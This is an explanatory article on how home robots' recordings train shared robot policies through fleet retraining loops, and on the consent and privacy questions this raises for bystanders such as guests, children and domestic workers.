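# Training general robot policies on data from home robots: consent, data poisoning, feedback loops and drift

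## How recordings from homes come to train a shared robot policy

In robotics, a "policy" is any rule that selects an action from what the robot senses at that moment. A general robot policy is one trained model that turns camera images, readings from the robot's own body and an instruction into movements, for many tasks and in many homes. Conventional robots run a separate program for each job. A company with a general policy trains one model and copies it to every robot it has deployed, so improving the model improves all of them.

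A fleet is the set of deployed robots that run versions of the same policy and send data back, and the maker is the company that trains and distributes that policy. A home robot needs cameras to act, and the maker can keep the recordings, use them to update the policy and send the new version to the whole fleet. Each such cycle is a retraining round. Recordings from one kitchen can therefore change, usually by a tiny amount, how a robot handles cups in another kitchen.

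### Vision-language-action models

Most general robot policies today are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The maker starts with a model already trained on images and text, and trains it further to produce movements. The robot then does not have to learn from scratch what a dishwasher looks like or what "put the mugs away" means, but it still has to learn how to move.

*Helix*, a technical post from Figure, a California company that builds humanoid robots, describes a VLA in two parts. The slow part interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes the result as a string of numbers to the fast part, which converts it into motor commands 200 times a second. According to third-party notes on *Helix*, the slow part has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and runs seven to nine times a second, while the fast part has 80 million parameters. The model is split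 because a large model alone would be too slow to catch a slipping plate.

The first Helix controlled only the robot's upper body. Its successor, Helix 02, controls every joint from the legs to the individual fingers, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. Helix 02 takes input from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own posture and joint positions.

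### Learning by copying and learning from outcomes

In imitation learning, a person operates the robot to perform a task, and the policy learns to copy the person's actions. Each instant of the recording contains what the robot sensed (*o*), the instruction (*l*) and the action the person chose (*a*). Training adjusts the policy's parameters so that its output, π(*o*, *l*), comes close to *a*. The simplest version minimises the average squared difference, (π(*o*, *l*) − *a*)², over all the instants in the data. According to the third-party notes, Helix is trained with a standard regression of roughly this sort. Other VLAs use more complex formulas, but the person's action is still the target.

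Copying demonstrations has two well-known weaknesses. The policy learns the demonstrator's slowness and mistakes along with the skill. Its own small errors also lead it into situations that no demonstration covers. For example, if the gripper closes a centimetre too low, the plate tilts. If no demonstrator ever tilted a plate, the policy's next prediction is worse, and the plate tilts further.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, something scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. For a household chore, the score can be as simple as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that maximising the expected score also maximises the success rate. Because nobody has to show the robot the best way to do the job, it can in principle become better than its teachers. But training depends on the outcome label, which records whether an attempt succeeded,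 and if that label is wrong, training reinforces the wrong behaviour.

Makers can combine the two methods. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, cleans homes with humanoids. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robots would first learn to imitate human performance and then to exceed it.

### What one episode contains

The unit of training data is the episode, the recording of one attempt at a task. For a robot loading a dishwasher it might look like this:

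| Part of the episode | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Images | Video of the sink, the rack and whoever walks past |
| Robot state | Joint angles, hand position, pressure on the fingertips |
| Instruction | "Load the dishwasher" |
| Actions | The stream of motor commands, from a person or from the policy |
| Outcome | Success or failure, perhaps with a note that a glass broke |

At 200 commands a second, a ten-minute episode contains 120,000 actions but may have only one outcome label. The images are the part that a stranger could recognise as somebody's home, but a maker cannot simply drop them, because the actions make sense only together with what the robot saw.

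Home episodes and their labels can come from four sources. The main one at present is remote operation, in which a person elsewhere controls the robot through its cameras. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reported in August 2026 that one trained operator watches the live feed throughout a Tau visit. To make beds and fold laundry, the operator physically performs the motions while sensors relay them to the robot, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of a reporter's experience as a customer. Every chore done this way is also a demonstration, so the maker collects data while the customer's home is being cleaned. 1X, which makes the NEO home humanoid, offers a similar service called Expert Mode, in which the owner schedules a time for a 1X employee to remotely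 supervise a task that NEO has not learned. Fortune (October 2025) noted that NEO had done none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

Human corrections are the second source. The policy runs until something goes wrong and a person takes over. CBS News found that Tau's technicians supervise the AI and step in when a robot gets stuck. A correction can be more useful than an ordinary demonstration of the same length, because it shows how to recover from a situation the policy's own errors created, such as the tilted plate.

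The third kind of episode comes from the robot's own attempts, made without a human operator. These need the least human labour and could in time outnumber the rest. It is hard to tell how many Tau already collects. Koch said in August that the robot did not know where to vacuum and that humans did most of the directing. In November the cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said that it could vacuum and mop without human help. The robot may have improved in between, or Weinzierl may have been talking about the mopping motions and Koch about choosing the room.

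Finally, customers' ratings and complaints can serve as outcome labels or point staff to episodes worth reviewing. They are the least documented of the four. Tau records what the robot cleaned on each job, how long it took and what went wrong, and a complaint allows supervisors to view the footage, but KTVU does not report that complaints feed into training. They would be an imprecise signal in any case. On the MIT Technology Review reporter's second visit, which went fairly well, the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. A customer who gave such a visit four stars would be rating an hour of work without identifying when the robot left a tap dripping.

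### Why makers want recordings from homes

Factories can keep a robot's surroundings nearly constant, but homes differ in layout, lighting, furniture and clutter, and each home changes from day to day. A laboratory with three mock kitchens can provide only a little of this variety. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robot-policy company Physical Intelligence, calls generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. To generalize, a robot must do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects.

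The other reason is a shortage of data. Developers of language models could start with text from the internet. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that no comparable archive records how hard to press on a mop or how best to grip a cup, so robot makers have to create one. Tau offers cheap cleaning in exchange for using the home as a training ground. The service launched at $30 an hour for a robot that costs about $50,000 to build and a trained remote operator, so the fee was probably not the only attraction for the company. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, attributes a similar strategy to 1X. It reports that 1X believes homes are the best place to train general-purpose robots and hopes for a "data flywheel", in which deployed robots gather data that improves the next version and so helps sell more robots.

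Some evidence suggests that makers could get much of this variety without putting robots in customers' homes. In September 2026 Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where it had never trained. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most of this success came from Figure's recordings of human behaviour, since a version trained without them, but with the same task-specific robot data and other training conditions, managed 9%. Figure had already announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, to build its training data faster, according to Figure's *Project Go-Big*.

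But video of people lacks the motor commands, fingertip readings and failures that a robot's own episodes record. A 56% success rate in the company's own test leaves many failures to learn from. It is an open question how much a fleet's recordings add once a maker has a large stock of human video, and the commercial case for collecting them depends on the answer.

### Robots in homes in late 2026

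Very few general-purpose robots work in homes yet. Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings, which leaves about 1,500 for all other uses, including homes.

1X has the largest announced fleet. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), the company opened preorders for NEO on October 28, 2025 and took 10,000 in five days, its entire planned production for a year. That figure measures demand more than sales, because a preorder required only a refundable $200 deposit on a robot that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. The factory in Hayward, California was in full production by April 2026, but its output was going first to 1X's own team, partly for testing in homes. The company promised that the first customers would have their robots before the end of the year. On November 3, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart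 Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and described employees who were using spare NEO heads to run the electronics in their houses. No report of a delivery to a paying customer seems to have appeared by then, though 1X may have made one without publicity. The public evidence therefore suggests that NEO's home data came from the company's own testing.

Tau opened its service in late July 2026 as an invitation-only pilot in San Francisco for up to 1,000 households. In August it had eight humanoids, most of them in use for development. Newsroom America reports that by early November Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings and was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit. The service is still at an early stage. On the reporter's first booking, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up, because heat had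 shut down the remote operator's equipment.

A couple of hundred visits of about an hour each come to perhaps 200 to 400 hours of robot time, depending on how many visits involved two robots. Helix was trained on about 500 hours of remotely operated recordings, according to the notes on that model, so Tau may have 40 to 80 percent as much. The service has averaged about 14 cleanings a week so far, and Koch wants to reach 1,000 a week in San Francisco by 2027. At that rate it would gather as much data as Helix's training set every few days. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, but Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots need another decade before they can do such work effectively.

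Other projects are smaller or later. Weave Robotics had seven of its stationary laundry-folding robots, called Isaac, gathering real-world data in San Francisco, according to the BBC article *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots*. A startup called Gatsby sent a humanoid to clean one paying customer's apartment in the same city, which Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* presents as a first for the United States. Tesla does not expect to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers until late 2027, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, lists hands, durability and AI as the obstacles.

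Even a fleet of this size records bystanders, such as a partner, child, guest or cleaner, who never accepted the terms that the account holder accepted when buying or booking the robot. A hostile household could also poison the data by staging or altering episodes so that the shared policy misbehaves in other people's homes. Each retrained policy acts differently from the one before it, which changes the data used to train the next one. This feedback loop can amplify errors while the homes themselves are also changing.

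## How a fleet's experience updates the policy

A retraining round has six steps: collection, outcome labelling, filtering, storage, update and release. The most detailed public accounts describe three research systems from 2026, all using two-armed robots from AGIBOT, a Chinese manufacturer that took part in the research. These accounts are good evidence of how a round works, but weaker evidence of how one would go in a household, because none reports a trial in a customer's home.

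### One round, step by step

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version of the loop, run on ten robots. Each robot runs the current policy, saves the episode locally and, when the episode ends, uploads it to a central training program called the learner. A supervisor can take over when a robot is about to fail, and the recording then also includes the supervisor's actions.

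A person or program then has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. A success-or-failure label is easy to record, but it cannot show that the robot did everything right except break a glass. A dataset from AGIBOT has more detailed labels, covering progress, completion, errors, disturbances and human interventions.

Filtering removes recordings, or parts of them, that might teach the policy the wrong behavior. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, trained their starting policies partly on human corrections. They kept only stretches in which a person controlled the robot for at least a second, and dropped the first moments after each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly. They also excluded the samples with the largest prediction errors from each update. As they point out, a large error does not prove that the person did anything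 wrong. In a home fleet, the same filter might remove recordings of unusual kitchens, which the maker most wanted to collect.

The remaining data usually goes into two stores. One holds demonstrations and other recordings from before deployment and does not change, while the other collects the fleet's episodes. A policy trained only on new episodes could lose skills that the robots have not used lately. SOP gives every task equal weight and uses recent prediction errors to set each task's mix of old and new data, with new data making up between 20% and 80%.

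Human corrections of a policy's own mistakes can improve it far more per hour than further demonstrations. When Pan and colleagues gave one model another 80 hours of demonstrations, its success rate rose from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of robot operation with human corrections raised the same model's success rate from 57.1% to 80.0%.

In SOP, a new version of the policy typically reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switches between episodes so that no recording mixes two versions. A maker can also test a new policy before adopting it. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adopts a new policy only after it improves the skills that the training targeted.

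### Learning While Deploying

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build on SOP but replace copying with reinforcement learning. They trained one policy on 16 robots and eight tasks. Four were grocery restocking tasks: filling shelves, correcting misplaced items, loading a freezer and loading an open cooler. The other four, which take three to five minutes each, were brewing Gongfu tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

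The reward is 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 at every other moment. To work out which of an episode's thousands of actions deserve the credit, the system trains a second network, the critic, to satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *r* + *γV*(*s*′).

Here *s* is the present situation (the images, the robot's state and the instruction), and *a* is the next second of movement. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the critic's score for that movement in that situation. The reward during that second is *r*, the situation one second later is *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is an estimate of how promising that later situation is. The discount *γ*, about 0.997 per second, makes distant success count for less, so a success four minutes away is worth about 0.49. Over many updates, the final reward of 1 spreads backwards through the episode to the movements that led to it.

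*V* is a deliberately optimistic estimate. The critic's scores for the recorded actions in a situation form a distribution, and the system sets *V* to the 90th percentile during fleet training, or lower where the scores are widely spread. Suppose that three ways of gripping a wet cup scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. A high percentile would be closer than the average to 0.9, the score of the grip that worked. When Wang and colleagues replaced the distribution with a single estimate, the average score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

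The policy then shifts towards movements with high scores:

*π*(*a* | *s*) ∝ *β*(*a* | *s*) · exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*λ*).

The left side is the probability that the improved policy *π* makes movement *a* in situation *s*, and ∝ means "in proportion to". *β* is a fixed reference policy that copies human demonstrations, so the formula favours movements that people might have made. *λ* controls how much the scores matter. At the value used, *λ* = 2, a movement that scores 0.9 gains 22% in relative probability over one that scores 0.5. The policy produces each movement by refining random noise in several steps, and training uses the slope of *Q* to adjust those steps. Fleet training changes only the part of the model that generates movement and leaves the part that interprets images and language frozen.

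The old store held 652.5 hours of data: about 337 of demonstrations, 128 of earlier robot attempts and 188 of "play", in which an operator deliberately explored ways to fail. Over four hours the fleet added about 60 robot-hours. The learner drew roughly equally from old and new data, so by the end it sampled an hour of new data about 11 times as often as an hour of old data. It released a new version of the policy every 50 training steps, with no other condition for release.

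| Method | What it learned from | Four long tasks | All eight tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain copying | Demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | Demonstrations, plus about 60 robot-hours with human corrections | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | Demonstrations, plus two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before fleet training | Old store only | 0.79 | 0.88 |
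| Learning While Deploying, after fleet training | Old store, plus about 60 robot-hours | 0.91 | 0.95 |

HG-DAgger copies a supervisor's corrections, while RECAP estimates which recorded actions were better than expected and trains the policy to favour them. The final policy was 19 points better than one trained by plain copying, and 12 of those points came from learning more from the existing data, before the fleet had added any. The new episodes mattered most on the long tasks.

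The headline figure of 95% measures different things for different tasks. For the grocery tasks, it counts complete successes. For the long tasks, trained evaluators gave each step 1 point, half a point if it had a small flaw or needed a single retry, or zero, and then averaged the steps. A score of 0.91 on a six-step task could therefore come from a robot that fails one step outright in about half of its attempts, which most people would not call a 91% success rate.

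Human operators also watched the training and took over when they judged it necessary. AGIBOT's account of the project, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), opens with an imagined home kitchen where the counter is slightly higher than in the lab. The experiments did not include such a kitchen. The learning method also has no explicit model of safety.

### Collective Experience Learning

Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid hiring more expert operators as the fleet grows. They trained a separate policy for each of five tabletop tasks, so they did not test one general policy. Each policy started with human demonstrations and corrections. Up to 96 robots then practised on their own, and from that point the policy copied only actions from their successful attempts.

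Failures determine which successes the policy trains on most. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end and searches the stored successes for similar stretches. It selects the ten closest and extends each by one second at both ends. The learner picks each short piece of successful movement *i* with probability *wᵢ*/Σ*w*, where *wᵢ* is the piece's weight. After every search, the new weight is 0.88*wᵢ* plus the fraction of the piece that falls inside the selected stretches. If robots keep dropping the lid of a phone box, the policy therefore gets more training on lids that went on properly.

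This selection made a large difference in a 16-robot test on phone packaging. The starting policy scored 79.2%. The full method raised this to 86.7%, while copying all successes equally lowered it to 64.2%. Sending out a new version every 500 training steps worked better than every 100 or every 1,500.

The new store is a rolling window of successful episodes and excludes the demonstrations and corrections from the preparation stage. Each training process keeps 350,000 frames, or about 100 phone-packaging episodes. With one process for every four robots, this is roughly 25 successes per robot, or about two hours of work. The system also writes episodes to permanent storage to recover from crashes, so a recording still exists after it leaves the window. Any changes the episode has already caused in the policy also remain.

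Each policy made 60 test attempts, without human intervention, on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. The table gives success rates over the 120 attempts, with the largest training fleet for each task.

| Task | Robots | Starting policy | RLT | RECAP | Collective Experience Learning | Human operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
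| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

RLT uses reinforcement learning on a single robot to adjust the starting policy's movements. Both RLT and RECAP received further human corrections in this comparison, but they had much less new experience than the fleet. For phone packaging, RLT used about 40 complete episodes and RECAP added 458 new ones, while the 96 robots collected 9,834 in a day. The comparison shows that a large fleet using this method did better, but not that the method learns more from each episode. One robot with human corrections reached 85.0%, almost as high as 16 robots without them.

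Training with a small fleet could even make the policy worse. On phone packaging, four robots gave 50.8% and eight gave 70.8%, both below the starting point. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Either way, home services with only a handful of robots could have the same problem.

All the training robots stood at one site. Staff labelled every episode, reset the objects and watched for danger, and the whole fleet stopped for an hour when they went to lunch. Results from the two test robots show that the skill transfers to another machine of the same model, but give little evidence that it would transfer to another room. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 had a 56% success rate over 420 blind-scored trials in unfamiliar homes. The robots, tasks and training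 all differ from AGIBOT's, so the gap between the two sets of figures does not measure how much harder homes are.

### One home episode in both systems

For example, a family might ask its robot to put the mugs in the dishwasher. The robot loads three mugs in four minutes, but the second lands on its side, and a visiting friend reaches in and stands it up. At the end, the account holder taps "done" on a phone.

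Uploading recordings from a home would also differ from uploading them from a laboratory. A phone-packaging episode is 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot produced one about every four minutes. At that rate, a home robot would need about 53 megabits per second of upload capacity. AGIBOT's site had a dedicated 30-gigabit-per-second link. A maker would probably have to compress the recordings or select among them, which would filter the data before anyone labelled it.

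Learning While Deploying turns the tap into a reward of 1 at the end of the episode. The images show the friend's hand, but none of the recorded robot actions set the mug upright. As the reward spreads back through the episode, the robot's careless placement gets some of the credit for the friend's correction. If a remote operator had fixed the mug with the robot's own arm, the recording would contain the corrective movement and the policy could learn it. The mistake could still get some credit, because the optimistic *V* gives a higher value to a situation when a high-scoring action, such as the operator's rescue, has been recorded there.

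One such episode would normally have a tiny effect. An eight-hour run of the 16-robot system produced 1,604 episodes. With half of each training batch coming from the new store, an episode of average length would supply about 0.03% of the training samples by the end of the run. That effect could reach the robots quickly, though, because in that run an episode typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new version of the policy took another 38 seconds to reach a robot.

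If the account holder had tapped "failed", the system would have kept the episode with a reward of 0. That would tend to lower the score of every action in the episode, including the two mug placements that the robot did well. Other episodes in which similar placements led to success would have to raise the scores of those placements again.

Collective Experience Learning treats the same recording more coarsely. If the episode ends with "done", the policy learns to copy every movement, including the bad placement. If it ends with "failed", the policy copies none of them, and the last few seconds become the search query. In those seconds the robot was withdrawing its hand from the third mug, so the method would find and emphasize good examples of withdrawing a hand, although the mistake happened minutes earlier.

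This mismatch is less likely in the laboratory. Under the tests' scoring rules, a flower-arrangement attempt fails if the vase moves by more than two centimetres, and a phone-packaging attempt ends after three consecutive missed grasps. With rules like these, a failed recording often ends close to the error. The system allows for a label that is a third of a second late, but a customer who finds the chipped mug that evening is several hours late.

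### Where a household can change the update

Most of the ways in which a household affects training are ordinary behaviour, although a hostile household could use the same openings on purpose.

| Point of influence | What someone might do | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of task | Ask for laundry every day and never for dishes | Laundry takes up more of the shared new store | Only the laundry policy gains experience |
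| Scene | Rearrange the kitchen, leave clutter or walk past | The critic and policy learn from those images | The images also affect which successes match a failure |
| Instruction | Speak vaguely or change the request halfway | Training may pair the words with the wrong movements | The same can happen, though the experiments used one fixed sentence per task |
| Unrecorded help | Stand a mug up by hand | The robot's earlier movements gain undeserved credit | The robot's earlier movements become examples to copy |
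| Interruption | Stop the robot or take an object away | A failure label lowers the scores of earlier movements | The seconds before the stop become the search query |
| Correction | Guide the arm or call a remote operator | The learner treats the correction as an ordinary action and judges it by the outcome | The preparation stage copies corrections, and the later stage does not collect them |
| Outcome label | Tap "done" or "failed", or complain | The label sets the reward for the whole episode | The label decides whether to copy the episode or use it as a query |
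| Reset | Empty the rack or leave it full | The next episode starts from a different scene | The next episode starts from a different scene |

The outcome label has the widest reach, since one tap affects every second of an episode in both systems. A maker can have someone other than the customer choose the label. Tau's remote operators, for example, could mark the result much as AGIBOT's staff did. But Tau plans to phase out its technicians, and Pan and colleagues list automatic success detection as an unsolved problem. If a program judged success from video, the household would no longer choose the label, but a friend who stood the mug up before the final frame could still get a failure labeled as a success.

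## Consent of the people a home robot records

In the dishwasher example, the friend who stood the mug upright became part of a training episode without agreeing to anything. Only the account holder had accepted the maker's terms. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the individual placing the pre-order, who also declares that they have read the company's privacy policy and consent to it. One person can agree to pay for a robot that a whole household uses, but it is harder to consent to filming on behalf of other people, who may have their own reasons to object.

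Consent, in the everyday rather than legal sense, depends on knowing what is going on and being able to refuse without giving up too much. Many people in a home with a robot would lack one or the other. *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) involved 36 people from 15 households. If one person in each household had bought a robot, the other 21 would have been bystanders in their own homes, not counting visitors.

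### Who can know and who can refuse

| Bystander | What they probably know | What refusing would involve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner or adult housemate | That the robot has cameras, and the terms if they read them | A disagreement at home, perhaps every time the robot runs |
| Child | That the robot can see, but little about storage or training | Persuading a parent, who may be the account holder |
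| Dinner guest | Whatever the host mentions | Asking the host to stop the robot, or leaving |
| Carer | That a robot is there, after the first visit | Raising it with the client or an employer |
| Domestic worker | That a robot is there, after the first visit | Risking the job |
| Neighbour seen through a window | Nothing | No opportunity to refuse |

The partner is best placed to refuse recording, since they can at least object before the robot arrives. A parent normally decides for a child, but a parent who wants the robot to clean the kitchen has an interest in consenting.

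Carers and domestic workers may understand that they are being recorded and still be unable to refuse. A cleaner who objects to the cameras might lose the client, and recordings of the cleaner's work could help train a robot to replace them. Newsroom America reports that Tau is considering home health care as a future use for its robots. The robots would then also record people receiving care, some of whom could not give reliable consent.

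Even people who meet a robot may not know whether a remote operator or an AI is controlling it, or how much choice they have, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out in its article *Privacy in the age of robotics*.

### What Tau and 1X tell their customers

Tau is open about the recording, which customers cannot decline. KTVU quotes the company's website as saying there is "no separate, sanitized copy" of the video. The models learn from the footage as the robot recorded it, including unblurred faces. Cameras on the robot's head and both wrists run throughout the visit. Tau also logs depth and spatial data, readings from the robot and every movement the operator makes, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage*.

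The company keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks to have it deleted, and even then it cannot "un-train" a model that has already learned from it. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau's terms also include a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence to the footage, which continues after the customer closes the account. The licence will still cover footage of a three-year-old recorded in 2026 when that child becomes an adult in 2041.

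Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in when booking, and the customer can mark any other room, area or object as off-limits. Tau says it has disabled the microphones, and it promises not to run facial recognition, build face templates or match faces across visits. This should stop the company from looking people up, but the footage is still not anonymous, because anyone who knows a guest would recognise them.

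Quite a few people could view the footage from Tau's home robots. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* describes the operators as background-checked employees who work from Tau's own facility. Supervisors and support staff who investigate complaints and safety problems also have access to the footage, as do the engineering team, contractors that store and process data, and an outside labelling company. The live feed goes only to Tau's facility, but staff can open saved video from elsewhere.

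Two of Tau's rules affect bystanders directly. An adult must stay at home for the whole visit, so the robot should never be alone with a child. Anyone present can stop the visit, whether or not they are the customer. This lets bystanders refuse, but only by ending the whole visit, and the customer then loses the fee unless Tau decides to refund it. The published accounts contain no mention of a separate agreement for other people in the home.

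1X gives owners of its NEO robot more choices. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports that a remote operator sees the home through a virtual-reality headset and cannot take control without the owner's approval. The owner can mark no-go zones, the company can blur people in the operator's view, and lights on NEO's "ear-rings" change colour while an operator is active. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's FAQ, in which the company says that it trains NEO on data from tasks in homes, that it does not sell this data or build profiles from it, and that owners can opt out.

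The opt-out is hard to reconcile with what the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal: "If you buy this product, it is because you’re OK with that social contract." The Jerusalem Post took this to mean that 1X would ask everyone who pre-ordered to let operators look into their home so the company could collect training data. AI News, a newsletter, describes a robot that runs locally by default and sends 1X only limited data for a particular request, which the company says "isn't stored". Perhaps 1X requires operator access for Expert Mode but treats training as optional.

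Everyone who pre-orders NEO consents to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers names, payment details, browsing and other contact with the company but does not mention video from a robot. Its paragraph on children says only that the website is "not directed to children", so it does not address children whom NEO might record at home. Buyers must later accept separate terms of sale, which may cover the robot's sensors, but 1X does not appear to have published a notice that does. For now, the public promises about NEO's recordings come from interviews and marketing pages rather than binding documents, and the only choices they describe are the owner's.

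### What people say they want

In July and August 2025, Li and colleagues brought their 15 households to a laboratory that resembled a living room. Participants, aged 3 to 67, marked on a plan of their own home where a robot could go. They then suggested features in response to invented situations, such as a robot rolling past while someone talked about plans for a surprise party. A researcher controlled a mobile robot called Temi to act out the suggestions, and the participants knew this.

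All the households wanted to decide when the robot collected data and what it kept. They wanted to review and delete recordings before these went into long-term storage for training. Some favoured doing this every night and others once a month. Either would take a lot of work, since an hour-long visit by a robot with Tau's three cameras could produce three hours of video. One participant thought that repeatedly telling a robot what not to collect would be "a little too much".

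About half of the households thought it important to restrict what guests could do with the robot, partly because they worried that a guest might see the family's private data. Some participants were uncomfortable collecting data on guests without permission, and suggested unplugging the robot or asking for each guest's consent. One couple in their sixties said they would explain what the robot could do and let guests decide whether to see it in action. The researchers obtained written consent from every adult and spoken assent from every child before a session of up to two hours.

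In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people in the United States by video call in March and April 2024. All of them owned a smart-home device and had used an AI chatbot. The interviews were about social robots, which are designed mainly to talk and keep people company, though the robot participants were asked to imagine could also move around and recognise faces. To make the answers more realistic, the researchers told participants that a company was developing the robot, and corrected this afterwards. They did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview.

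Most participants had little or no concern about buying such a robot for themselves, but most worried about a child using one. One mother said her daughter might change clothes in front of it, and another participant wanted the robot to ask permission before using a child's image. Only a few named bystanders as their main concern about a shared robot, and nobody raised the risk that a trained model might memorise private information. People who have not thought of that risk cannot really have accepted it.

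Both studies had highly educated samples and recruited people as members of, or potential buyers for, their own households. Neither recruited people as guests or cleaners in someone else's home. Bell and colleagues also excluded people who had used smart-home devices without owning one, a group that would include many bystanders. The studies are therefore better evidence of what owners would do for bystanders than of what bystanders want.

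### Five remedies at one dinner

Suppose a robot guided by a remote operator clears the table while a family has a friend over for dinner. The friend hands the robot a plate. Later, the family's six-year-old runs past in a towel. The robot's maker plans to keep the evening's episodes for training.

Some of Bell and colleagues' participants wanted a light or sound to show when the robot was collecting data. The friend could tell from NEO's coloured lights that an operator was connected, if somebody had explained the colours. The child would understand much less from them. The lights also indicate remote control rather than recording, and a robot could be saving video for training when no operator is connected. With a separate recording light, the maker would lose very little data, and only when somebody noticed the light and moved out of view.

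A spoken notice would be easier to understand. As the friend sat down, the robot could announce that it was recording and that the company would train on the video. But the friend also needs a way to answer. Tau's operators can talk to people in the home through a speaker, but they cannot hear a reply because the microphones are off. This keeps conversations private, but it also means the operators would not hear a friend who said "please don't film me." The friend could end the visit at the host's expense, but few dinner guests would want to do that. Nobody seems to have measured how many people would refuse if refusing were easy, so it is unknown how much training data would be lost.

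The households in Li and colleagues' study meant different things by a "guest mode". Some wanted the robot to stay inactive unless a household member gave permission, while others wanted limits on what it could do or say around visitors. In the version the researchers recommend, guests cannot see users' data or give the robot tasks without permission. This protects the household, but the robot's manufacturer could still collect video of guests. To prevent that, the robot would have to stop saving video in guest mode. It could still use its cameras to avoid bumping into guests and discard the images afterwards.

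The maker would then lose every episode with a visitor in it. These episodes are valuable because robots have to learn to take plates from people and to wait when somebody is in the way, and a policy trained only on evenings without guests would have less practice at both. The host might also forget to switch guest mode on. Switching it on automatically would require the robot to distinguish residents from visitors, probably by storing the residents' faces or voices. Guest mode also would not apply to the child, who lives there.

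On-device blurring could protect both of them if it covered the copy that the maker stores and trains on. 1X describes blurring people so that the operator cannot see them, which prevents a stranger from watching the child in real time. This does not by itself blur the stored copy, and 1X's public descriptions do not make clear what happens to that copy. Ecovacs, a Chinese robot vacuum maker, claims to do more. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, it said that it anonymises data on the machine and uploads only the result. *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, reports that this includes blurring areas where the machine detects a human shape.

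Blurring people is easier for a robot vacuum, which mostly needs to know where their feet are. A robot that accepts a plate needs to see the friend's fingers and judge when they have let go. Blurring the friend's whole body in the stored video would hide those fingers, and in the earlier example the mug would appear to move upright on its own. Blurring only faces would keep most of this information but do little to protect the privacy of a child in a towel. An operator with a blurred view might also pull at the plate too early, and the policy would learn from that mistake.

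If a maker trains a policy on images in which people are blurred, but the policy sees them clearly in real homes, those images will differ from anything in its training data. The robot would probably have to apply the same blur before the policy acts, and would lose some detail when it most needs to be careful around a person. The software that detects people can also fail. It might miss a child half hidden under the table or a face reflected in the oven door, and leave them unblurred. Blurring people also leaves names on envelopes and other clues to who lives there visible.

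Per-person deletion would let the friend ask the maker to remove every recording they appear in. The maker could find those recordings by the date of the dinner, if the friend remembered it and the maker accepted requests from people without accounts. Otherwise it would need to search for the friend's face, which Tau has promised not to do. Parents could ask on the child's behalf, but a child recorded every week would appear in a large part of the household's data.

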